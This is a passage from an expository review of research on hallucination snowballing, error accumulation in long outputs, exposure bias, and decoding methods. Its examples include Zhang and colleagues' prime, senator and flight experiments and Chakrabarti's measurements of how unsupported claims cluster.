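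The problem also depends on the task. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, studied models that produce inflected words, such as "walked" from "walk" and "past tense". The empty string was almost never the most probable output, and greedy decoding often found the output that was. Step-by-step normalization alone therefore does not make the empty string the most probable output. This may be partly because single words are short, so small losses in probability at each step have less chance to build up.

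Language models similarly favor short texts. When Talwar and colleagues trained the base model to match the power distribution, it collapsed because shorter solutions have higher total probabilities. They note that the approximate samplers avoid this collapse because these samplers do not reach their target, much as beam search avoided empty translations. The same bias affects best-of-N. When Talwar and colleagues ranked the base model's answers by total log-probability instead of the average per token, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 67.2% to 62.6%, slightly below that of a single low-temperature sample.

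Sharpening may also cut reasoning short in models tuned to reason at length. Azizi and colleagues found that low temperature reduced the accuracy of one such model, Qwen3-4B, on programming tasks from 46.8% to 40.8%. They suggest that strong sharpening from the first token makes the model finish too quickly. Their sampler, which increases α gradually over the first 100 tokens, reached 50.6%.

A text's probability is the chance that the model will write exactly those words. It depends on the text's length, how many other wordings compete with it, and anything the model has learned about the facts. The most probable text is not necessarily the truest, and other signals can improve on probability. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, measured how many layers it takes for the network's prediction of each token to settle. Predictions tended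 to settle slightly later in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. This signal was only a little better than chance at distinguishing individual solutions, but adding it to Karan and Du's acceptance rule raised accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and test, by a median of about four points.

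## Whether models reject their own claims when asked separately

The decoding experiments measured how often a model's final answer was right, not whether the model would reject its false claims in a fresh session. Zhang and colleagues tested the latter on a larger scale in the experiment that the 9677 example comes from.

### Primes, senators and flights

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first asks whether a number is prime, using only primes picked at random between 1,000 and 20,000. The second asks whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, when none did. The third lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another, when none does. In each set, justifying a wrong answer requires a specific false claim, such as a factorization, a senator's name or a flight that is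 not on the list.

The researchers collected wrong answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 under greedy decoding. The models justified every wrong answer. The researchers then extracted the false claim and asked the same model about it in a new session. For a factorization, they asked whether each factor divides the number. For a route, they listed the flights again and asked whether the suspect flight was valid. They counted a claim as snowballed if the model rejected it.

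In one answer, GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania. It correctly wrote that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College, but added that he had also attended Pennsylvania's law school. When asked separately whether Pennsylvania was Hale's alma mater, it said no and named Bowdoin. GPT-4 repeated other false claims when asked separately. For example, it wrote that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth, and said so again in the new session, so that error did not count as snowballed.

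The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 answered 16.6% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 39.87%. Averaged over the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87.03% of its own false supporting claims and ChatGPT 67.37%. Zhang and colleagues reran the two OpenAI models in March 2024 and published a second version of the paper that year, adding Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. Each cell below gives the share of questions the model answered wrongly, then the share of those wrong answers whose supporting claim it rejected.

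| Model | Flights | Primes | Senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | 82.0%, 96.6% | 67.8%, 36.9% | 30.6%, 68.6% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 88.4%, 94.3% | 74.8%, 92.5% | 87.0%, 74.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.4%, 97.3% | 49.6%, 86.7% | 53.0%, 97.0% |
| ChatGPT, March 2024 | 97.0%, 95.7% | 94.6%, 99.4% | 74.2%, unclear |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 76.2%, 93.4% | 98.8%, 96.8% | 52.6%, 90.1% |

The senator figures for ChatGPT are less certain than the rest. The 2023 counts, 98 rejections out of 153, come to 64.1%, but the published rate is 68.6%. The 2024 counts include more wrong answers than the model gave.

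### Why the error rates say little and the flights say most

All three question sets ask whether an example of something exists, and the correct answer is always that none does. A model that habitually answers that one exists would fail nearly every question, even if it didn't perform poorly on such questions in general.

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024 on the same sets and had them give the verdict before the justification. GPT-4 was wrong 86% of the time and Llama 3 70B 87%. RedPajama 3B, one of the smallest and weakest models tested, had the lowest error rate, at 39%. The right answer is "Yes" for primes and "No" for the other two sets, so always answering "No" would be wrong on a third of the questions and always answering "Yes" on two thirds. GPT-4 did worse than both, so it was not just repeating one word. It tended to give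 whichever verdict implied that an example existed.

"Not prime" is a sensible guess for a model that cannot test a number before its first token. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, and about 22% of the odd ones, so the guess is usually right. On a set made up entirely of primes, it is always wrong.

The second stage has a weakness on primes too, because "No" is both the wrong verdict on a prime and the answer that counts as rejecting a false factor. A program that answered "No" to every question about numbers would therefore be wrong about every prime and reject every factor, and so look like a perfect case of snowballing. Both OpenAI models came close to this pattern in March 2024. The experiment did not include true factors, which would have shown whether the models could tell them from false ones.

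The flight questions are better evidence because the wrong verdict is "Yes" and the rejection is "No", so a model that always gave the same answer could not produce both. Missing knowledge is also an unlikely explanation, because the prompt contains the complete list of flights each time. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a route with at least one false step for 442 of the 500 questions, and rejected the false step in 417 of those cases.

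The relevant facts about senators were often available in training. Ravichander and colleagues searched large text collections for the colleges of senators about whom six open models had made false claims. The Llama models' training data are not public, so for those models they searched a likely source, a web collection called C4. C4 commonly contained a Wikipedia article with the correct college. A model can fail to learn a fact that is in its training data, but GPT-4's 323 rejections suggest that it had learned many of these facts.

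### The proposed mechanism

Zhang and colleagues attribute these claims to the model's opening guess, which it then has to support to stay coherent. After "No, 9677 can be factored into", no smaller factors can truthfully complete the sentence. The model has to name false ones or retract its verdict, which GPT-4 occasionally did. In the 2024 version, they suggest that models rarely do this because their training text contains few examples of a false statement followed by a correction. Authors usually fix the mistakes they notice while drafting, so those mistakes don't appear in the published text.

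This explanation does not depend on local normalization. A whole-sequence model fitted to the same finished texts would also give low probability to an answer that contradicts itself halfway through. If the model had no way to compute whether 9677 is prime, it could rank a fluent false answer above a fluent true one.

The temperature results also count against normalization as the cause. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9.

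| Model | Temperature | Wrong answers | Supporting claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 83.40% | 87.03% |
| GPT-4 | 0.6 | 82.53% | 86.13% |
| GPT-4 | 0.9 | 81.67% | 84.87% |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 60.13% | 67.37% |
| ChatGPT | 0.6 | 58.53% | 66.77% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9 | 58.53% | 66.77% |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 comes close to sampling from the model's own distribution over complete answers. GPT-4's complete answers with the wrong verdict must therefore have had roughly four fifths of the total probability, averaged over the questions, and normalizing that distribution once per answer would not change their share. In a new session, GPT-4 would still reject most of the claims supporting those verdicts. Checking claims in a new session and adding up the probabilities of complete answers by verdict can therefore give conflicting results in many cases.

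These figures are for verdicts and don't show which single answer was most probable. If the false verdicts were spread over many wordings, as in the toy model, beam search should help.

Zhang and colleagues could not try beam search on GPT-4, but for the 2024 version they ran it on Llama 2 70B, keeping ten partial answers at each step to look further ahead through the model's probabilities. Errors fell from 49.6% to 35.2% on primes and from 97.4% to 91.8% on flights, but rose from 53.0% to 73.0% on senators. Overall accuracy did not change, because Llama 2 got 1,000 of the 1,500 questions wrong with or without beam search. It still rejected 82.4% of its false claims about primes and 86.3% of those about senators.

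### Working before answering

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question had a much larger effect on the OpenAI models. GPT-4's error rate fell from 83.40% to 3.87% and ChatGPT's from 60.13% to 9.40%. Neither model made any mistakes about senators. The weights, softmax and greedy decoding were the same, but the models now wrote the relevant facts before the verdict. This fits the theoretical result that intermediate text adds computing power only if it comes before the answer.

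When step-by-step answers were wrong, the model still rejected most of the false claims in them. GPT-4 rejected 94.90%, averaged over the two sets in which it made any errors. But this percentage covers only 58 wrong answers. Of these, 55 contained claims that GPT-4 rejected, compared with 1,086 such answers under the original prompt. In the middle of its reasoning in one answer, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then chose the invented one to continue the route. In a new session, it said that this flight did not exist.

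The prompt did not help every model. Llama 2's average error rate was 66.87% with it and 66.67% without. With the prompt, the model made fewer mistakes about flights and senators, but its error rate on primes rose from 49.6% to 73.4%.

The benefit also shrank on longer questions. In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues combined three problems into one question, such as which of three states had ever had a senator from a particular university. Even with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 got 56.87% of these wrong and ChatGPT 60.20%.

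Having three chances to make a mistake explains only part of this. If GPT-4 had erred on each part independently at its single-question rate, it would have gotten about 12% of the combined flight questions wrong, 21% of the prime questions and none of the senator questions. The actual figures were 40.0%, 70.4% and 60.2%. After reading the answers, the researchers concluded that the models had gone back to giving an answer before reasoning through it. GPT-4 rejected 77.73% of the resulting false claims in a new session.

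### Newer models and other checks

Reasoning models learn to write a long chain of thought before answering, so they ought to avoid committing to an answer before working it out. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) tested them on a task much like the flight task. The models had to decide whether they could colour the points of a graph so that no two linked points had the same colour. All of them sometimes invented links, and some of their wrong answers would have been correct if those links had been in the prompt.

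Many responses with invented links still reached the right verdict, either because the extra links made no difference or because the model noticed its mistake and corrected it. The researchers saw a considerable number of such corrections but could not count them systematically. The experiment did not ask the models about the invented links in a new session, so it does not provide a rejection rate to compare with GPT-4's. It does show that a model that writes its reasoning first can correct a mistake before giving its verdict, whereas the models of 2023 rarely corrected themselves after giving theirs.

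The claims about flights and factors in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are also unusually easy to check. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) had several models look for 346 false figures in the output of a chain of cooperating models. Llama 3 70B caught 51.4% of them, GPT-4o 72.0%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. All of them checked the same figures, so this did not test whether each model rejects its own claims. The study attributes the misses to the task, because a checker without the source cannot tell a wrong number of a plausible size from a right one. Similarly, a model that accepts its own false claim in a new session may have no means of checking it. The high rejection rates in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may therefore not carry over to dates, quotations or statistics.

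Some checks compare several answers from the same model without asking it to judge a claim. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple version on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it declined to answer. This reduced the number of wrong answers for all four models, so they did not repeat some of their wrong answers on a second attempt. It also reduced the number of right answers, so disagreement between two attempts is an imperfect sign of error.

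Comparing a model's repeated answers would often miss a wrong verdict like GPT-4's on 9677, since a second attempt would probably start with the same word. Checks based on disagreement may also work less well after the first error in a text. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy, which is high when a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. For four small models, it was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run.

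### Falsehoods as errors of judgment

In the main rival account, the order in which a model writes matters less. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces falsehoods to initial training on text, which leaves some errors unavoidable, and to the tests developers use afterwards, which reward guessing.

For the first stage, they relate producing text to judging it. Divide all plausible responses into a set V of valid ones and a set E of false ones, and suppose that the training data contain no errors. A language model can then serve as a judge. It accepts a response as valid if the probability it gives to the complete response is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false responses. To test the judge, draw half of the examples from the training distribution and the other half evenly from E. The theorem states that

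rate of false responses ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted responses.

The proof starts with the judge's error rate. Since each half of the test counts equally, twice this rate is the share of false responses the judge accepts plus the share of valid examples it rejects. The model gives each accepted false response a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of false responses accepted is at most the total probability of those accepted responses. The share of valid examples rejected is at most δ more than the probability the model gives to all rejected responses, valid and false. Each rejected valid response has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total is at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the probability belongs to rejected false responses. Adding the probabilities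 of the accepted and rejected false responses gives the model's rate of false responses, and rearranging gives the theorem.

The last two terms are often small. There are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny for questions about birthdays. The usual training loss also pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of the accepted responses up or down. δ need not stay small after later training, so the theorem does not imply that a finished chatbot must produce falsehoods. A model can also avoid them by declining to answer, but it then fits the training text less well.

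The judge uses only the probability of the complete response, so the result holds whether a model normalizes at every token or once per answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that, statistically, writing one word at a time matters no more for a language model than for a human speaker. A model that normalizes once per answer and couldn't tell true birthdays from false ones would be subject to the same bound.

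They describe several reasons why the judge might fail. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. In a simplified setting, the rate of false responses is at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

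The second part of the account concerns grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a small chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine graded this way. They propose changing the incentive by stating in the question that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is greater than t. At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

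### What guessing explains

This account fits the opening verdicts well. As with the letter count, the model cannot do the work the 9677 question requires before its first token, but it can do much better if it writes out the steps. Grading explains why the model gives a verdict anyway, and since most numbers are not prime, "No" is the verdict most likely to earn the point. GPT-4's mistaken claim that Willis Smith had a degree from Dartmouth also fits, because the model made it in both sessions and may never have learned the right college.

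The invented flights are harder to explain this way. The facts were in the prompt, so it does not matter how often they appeared in training, and GPT-4 judged the same flights correctly when asked about them separately. The theorem gives only a lower bound, so a model can still produce many false responses even if its judgments are nearly perfect. But the theorem does not explain why a model would do so. The judgments in the theorem also come from a probability threshold, which need not agree with the model's answer to a direct question.

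Grading by final answer also doesn't reward the false support, since a grader who checks only the verdict gives no credit for a factorization, true or false. A model that noticed that 13 does not divide 9677 and changed its verdict to "prime" would gain a point if the grader counted its final verdict. These incentives therefore explain why GPT-4 guessed, but they give it no reason to keep the guess once it has evidence against it. The 2025 paper lists snowballing and exposure bias among the causes that other researchers have proposed, but analyses neither. Chakrabarti objects to the account on similar grounds, citing evidence that one false claim makes the next more likely within the same answer.

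The two accounts are compatible, since a model can guess its verdict for the reasons Kalai and colleagues give and then support it for the reason Zhang and colleagues give. The fresh-session test cannot show how much the second step contributes. The new session removes the wrong verdict, but it also gives the model a simpler task, checking a single candidate instead of finding a route or a factor. A model might invent a flight because it has already written "Yes", or because it is worse at finding flights than at checking them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the task the same and change only the verdict already in the context.

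## Measurements of error growth in long outputs

If a false statement in the context makes another one more likely, a model's error rate should rise as it writes. The best-known argument about long outputs assumes a constant rate. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented it at a New York University debate in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that 100 tokens are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a much longer text will almost certainly contain an error.

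The calculation assumes that every token has the same chance of error, that errors at different tokens are independent, and that no later token can repair an earlier mistake. None of these assumptions concerns how the probabilities are normalized.

The same formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps that a model can complete with success rate s when its accuracy per step is p:

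steps = ln s / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points lets it complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Neither use of the formula tests whether errors lead to more errors. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) point out in *The Deterministic Horizon* that the chance of an error-free text depends only on the error rates when all earlier steps are correct. Once a text contains one error, it has failed, so later errors don't affect this chance. To detect self-conditioning, researchers have to score each step separately and, ideally, manipulate the errors in the context.

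### Uneven and correlated errors

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun's argument by replacing the single error rate with two. A few key tokens, such as those that state a fact or a logical relation, have a high error rate. The rest follow from grammar and nearby text, and models rarely get them wrong. For n tokens, of which k are key tokens, the formula becomes:

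P(all correct) ≈ (1 − key error rate)ᵏ × (1 − other error rate)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a text of 1,000 tokens has ten key tokens with a 5% error rate each, and errors elsewhere are negligible, the text is entirely correct about 60% of the time. If every token instead had a 1% error rate, it would be entirely correct about 0.004% of the time.

How quickly the probability of a correct output falls with length depends on how k grows. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If k stayed at 9% of the text, the probability would still fall exponentially, but at a different rate. Their more hopeful forecasts hold only if k grows more slowly than the text or stops growing. They suggest it might, because even a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical decisions, but they present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that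 nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

They also expect that after a mistake at a key token, a language model will fluently continue the wrong claim. The opening "No" in GPT-4's answer about 9677 fits this description. Under the two-rate model, disastrous errors are therefore rarer, but early commitment to a false claim can still occur.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the independent-error formula fits the data poorly. They tested three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) on about 200,000 prompts from eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list. They instead assume that small inaccuracies in how the network draws on earlier tokens add up over the text, and that the output goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold.

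The resulting formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table uses r = 0.0001 as an illustration and sets the independent-error formula to agree with it at a length of 100.

| Length of task | Accuracy, threshold model | Accuracy, independent errors |
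|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

So dropping the assumption that errors are independent does not always lead to a prediction of higher accuracy on long outputs. In this example, accuracy stays high for longer and then drops faster. Raju and Netrapalli report an excellent fit for many combinations of task and model, systematic deviations for some, and complete failure in one case. They scored only whether the whole output was correct, so we cannot tell from their data whether one mistake led to another.

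### The earlier dispute over exposure bias

Researchers debated error growth before chatbots became common, usually as "exposure bias". He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* that if a model's own text harms what it writes next, replacing that text with human writing should improve the continuation.

Researchers gave a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by 20 to 60 tokens from either the real article or the model itself. The model then wrote 20 more tokens, which the researchers scored for quality and diversity. Continuations of real passages scored at most about 1% better than continuations of the model's own passages, and this advantage did not grow meaningfully with the length of the passage. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters scored continuations of real passages 0.02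 to 0.04 points higher for quality and 0.11 to 0.13 points higher for consistency with the context.

A second measure compared a model's next-word probabilities with the true ones. Because nobody knows the true probabilities for human text, He and colleagues used a 16-layer model in place of the human author and trained a 4-layer model on its output. The smaller model's predictions were at most about 3% further from the true probabilities after text it had generated itself than after text from the larger model, again with no upward trend.

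More severe damage to the context had a larger effect. When He et al. shuffled the words of the real passage, the continuation scored 6–10% worse on one quality measure, and the distance between the model's next-word probabilities and the true ones rose by almost 90%. But the harm faded as the model wrote more text after the shuffled passage. The researchers call this self-recovery and suggest that it may prevent errors from accumulating.

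Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They had the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens. At each position, they measured how far its next-token probabilities were from those of a reference model, GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and then added up these divergences.

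If errors did not accumulate, the total would equal the number of tokens times the average divergence on human text. The actual total exceeded this baseline by 39% with sampling at temperature 1, 61% with greedy decoding and 70% with beam search. The excess grew roughly in proportion to length. Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the total as near-quadratic, which is the worst case in the traditional theory of imitation learning. In that worst case, however, the total for a text of several hundred tokens could be several hundred times the baseline, far more than the measured 1.4 to 1.7 times.

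Several differences in method help explain the disagreement. He and colleagues mainly used ordinary sampling, which produced the smallest excess in the later study. Greedy decoding and beam search made GPT-2 extremely repetitive. About 90% of the four-token sequences in its greedy output were repeats, compared with 19% under sampling. Such text is unlike the human writing that GPT-2 learned from, so larger errors are unsurprising. It is also unfamiliar to the reference model, so that model is a less reliable standard.

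He and colleagues also looked at only the next word or the next 20 tokens, after passages of no more than about 100 tokens, while Arora and colleagues added up errors over much longer texts. He and colleagues used distances with an upper limit, so a very bad prediction counts for little more than a bad one. The divergence that Arora and colleagues used has no upper limit, so a few very bad predictions can account for much of the total.

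Neither group checked facts, so a fluent paragraph that defends a false claim could closely resemble real text and do well on both tests. As He and colleagues also point out, a model that ignored its context completely would show no exposure bias on their test, however badly it wrote.

### A running sum with an altered history

Sinha and colleagues isolated self-conditioning by changing the errors in a model's context while keeping the task the same. Their prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one word, adds its number to a running total and answers with the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

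All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Separate tests of looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers gave nearly perfect results, so the difficulty lay in combining these operations while keeping track of the total.

To see whether the error rate itself was rising, the researchers scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure also fell over time, probably because the context was getting longer and because it contained more mistakes.

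The researchers separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by replacing the model's earlier answers with their own, in the same format, and making a chosen fraction of them wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which shows the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they increased the fraction of wrong answers. Neither length nor unusually difficult problems can explain this second drop, because the number of turns was the same in each case and the researchers had chosen the errors.

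Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But errors in the history reduced their accuracy too, and Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning increased with size. They suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains. This ability helps a model learn from correct examples in a prompt, but it also makes wrong totals more likely after a series of wrong totals.

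Self-conditioning disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to seek the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. They also suggest that the models may have treated each turn more independently because the test removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the context. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to earlier answers.

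Gemma 3 models still made more mistakes after a history with errors when they were asked to think step by step, although this result is harder to interpret because the researchers had to invent the earlier reasoning as well as the answers. Asking the Gemma 3 models to check the previous total before each turn helped at first, but the checks soon filled their context and accuracy collapsed. The same instruction made almost no difference to the Qwen3 reasoning models, which often made mistakes in the checks.

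Gemma 3 12B remained accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its context, and the fewer turns they kept, the more it improved. Dropping earlier turns removes old errors and shortens the text at the same time, so the result does not show which change helped. The method also suits a running sum unusually well, since the next total depends only on the last one, while a legal argument or a proof may depend on something many pages earlier.

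The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop case, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which steps in such tasks are correct is subjective.

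### Inherited errors and new ones

An error in the context can make later outputs wrong even when the model makes no new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records, one per message, and number each one without writing out any reasoning. With nothing added to the messages, the model made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then increased one number in the model's history by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and did not correct it. In a second set of 20 runs, each later message included the last correct number, and the model returned to the right count within one or two steps.

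Every number after the change was wrong, but the model still added one each time, so it would have scored perfectly on Sinha and colleagues' measure of accuracy per turn. Snowballed claims combine inherited errors with new ones. GPT-4 kept its wrong verdict on 9677, as Qwen3-8B kept the wrong count, but it also produced a new error, a false factorization, to support that verdict.

The same experiment shows that an error rate can rise for reasons unrelated to earlier errors. The model also had to flag records it had already seen, and its error rate on this task rose from about 0.2% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards. Part of the reason is that the later steps were harder, since records that repeated after a gap of 150 or 300 steps could do so only late in the run. When the gap was 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second.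 Later in the run, the model also mistook more new records for repeats, perhaps because it had more old records to confuse them with.

Irrelevant text can cause errors too. When Serval inserted a block of unrelated material before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, although its history had contained no numbering errors until then.

### Why errors cluster

Guo and colleagues measured how often one error follows another in written reasoning, using tasks that require a model to track an exact state through a series of operations. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an incorrect one, a ratio of 2.87.

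Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but so could differences in difficulty between problems. If four fifths of the problems were easy, with a constant error rate of 1% per step, and one fifth were hard, with a constant rate of 12%, the overall error rate would be about 3% after a correct step and 9% after an error, even if no error affected any other. This is because a step that follows an error is more likely to belong to a hard problem. These figures are almost identical to the measured ones.

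Errors would also cluster if the error rate rose with position. Guo and colleagues propose such a rise and attribute it to attention becoming more spread out as the reasoning gets longer. In their illustration for GPT-4o, the rate starts at 2% and increases by 0.1 percentage points per step. Over 60 steps, this would make an error only about 12% more likely after another error, so position alone cannot account for a ratio of 2.87. Differences in difficulty between problems could account for it, but the published rates do not separate problems by difficulty.

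### False claims in long factual answers

Chakrabarti's July 2026 study examines error growth in factual writing. It covers models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, all answering without a separate reasoning stage. Claude split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence. Chakrabarti then compared how often unsupported claims followed supported claims with how often they followed other unsupported claims.

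Some topics are harder than others, which would make unsupported claims cluster as in the example above. To reduce this problem, the table includes only answers with both kinds of claim.

| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
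| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The relative risk, which is the second rate divided by the first, rises with model size, and Chakrabarti concludes that larger models snowball faster. But both rates fall as models get larger, and the difference between them hardly changes from 1.7B to 8B (20, 21 and 21 percentage points). The relative risk rises mainly because the first rate, its denominator, gets smaller. For the smallest model, the relative risk could not have exceeded 1.35, because the first rate was already 74% and the second cannot exceed 100%.

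Unsupported claims also clustered under greedy decoding, so the pattern does not require random sampling. On a subset of 32 prompts, the relative risk for five Qwen3 models ranged from 1.43 to 2.14 but did not rise steadily with model size.

Comparing only mixed answers does not control for differences in difficulty within an answer. A biography may move from a famous person's career to the names of distant relatives, and a model that knows little about the relatives could make several mistakes in a row even if no mistake caused the next.

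The study's main measure, "degradation", is the relative increase in the rate of unsupported claims from the start of an answer to the end. The next table converts it to approximate rates for LongFact++, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers.

| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative increase | Unsupported at the end | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
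| Qwen3-1.7B | 38% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

On this benchmark, the largest model was the most reliable at both the start and the end of the answer, although the paper's abstract opens with "Bigger language models are less reliable." The largest model's rate of unsupported claims at the end was lower than the 1.7B model's rate at the start. From start to end, its rate rose about three times as much as the 1.7B model's in relative terms, but slightly less in percentage points.

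The most dramatic figure, a 39-fold increase in degradation from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-32B, comes from a set of biographies. The rate of unsupported claims rose by 5.8% of its starting value for the smaller model and by 229.6% for the larger one. But the smaller model's rate started at 90%, so it had little room to rise. The larger model's rate rose from about 14% to 45%, still less than half the smaller model's.

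The decline within answers is substantial and appears in all three families. Self-conditioning is one possible cause. Another is that writers, and models trained on their texts, tend to put the best-known facts first and more obscure ones last.

### An intervention guided by a stronger model

Chakrabarti also tried to reduce later errors by intervening as a model writes. A larger model from the same family, called the oracle, reads along and computes its own probability for every candidate token. The difference between the two models on a token x is

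δ(x) = log p(x) − log p_oracle(x)

where p is the smaller model's probability. The average of δ over the smaller model's distribution is the KL divergence between the two models. Chakrabarti calls the variance of δ "risk". It is high when the smaller model is considering some tokens that the oracle finds much less likely and others that the oracle finds about as likely or more so.

The intervention begins when the smaller model gives unusually little probability to the oracle's preferred token. For two tokens at a time, it replaces p(x) with a distribution proportional to

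p(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

where μ is the average of δ. The squared term lowers the probability of tokens whose δ is far from average. The procedure chooses λ to reduce the variance to a set fraction, such as half, and ν to keep the average at μ.

The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% across six models. For example, it fell from 21.9% to 8.8% for Qwen3-14B and from 60.6% to 39.4% for OLMo-3-7B. The answers stayed the same length, and the number of claims changed by less than 10%. Increasing the variance instead did not help the Qwen3 models or OLMo-3-7B, so the benefit did not come merely from disturbing the model.

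It is less clear that the intervention works by interrupting self-conditioning. The oracle determines when to act and which tokens lose probability, so the smaller model gets help from a model that knows more. Chakrabarti replies that keeping the average fixed prevents the oracle from supplying the answer, since tokens the oracle rates unusually highly also lose probability. This limits the help but does not remove it. The intervention also leaves earlier false claims in the context, so it does not test how the next claims would change without them.

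The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the Qwen3 and OLMo data come from about 20 answers per model and Chakrabarti chose the best-performing setting for each model after seeing the results. Chakrabarti describes the reduction as an upper limit for this kind of control and does not propose the method for practical decoding.

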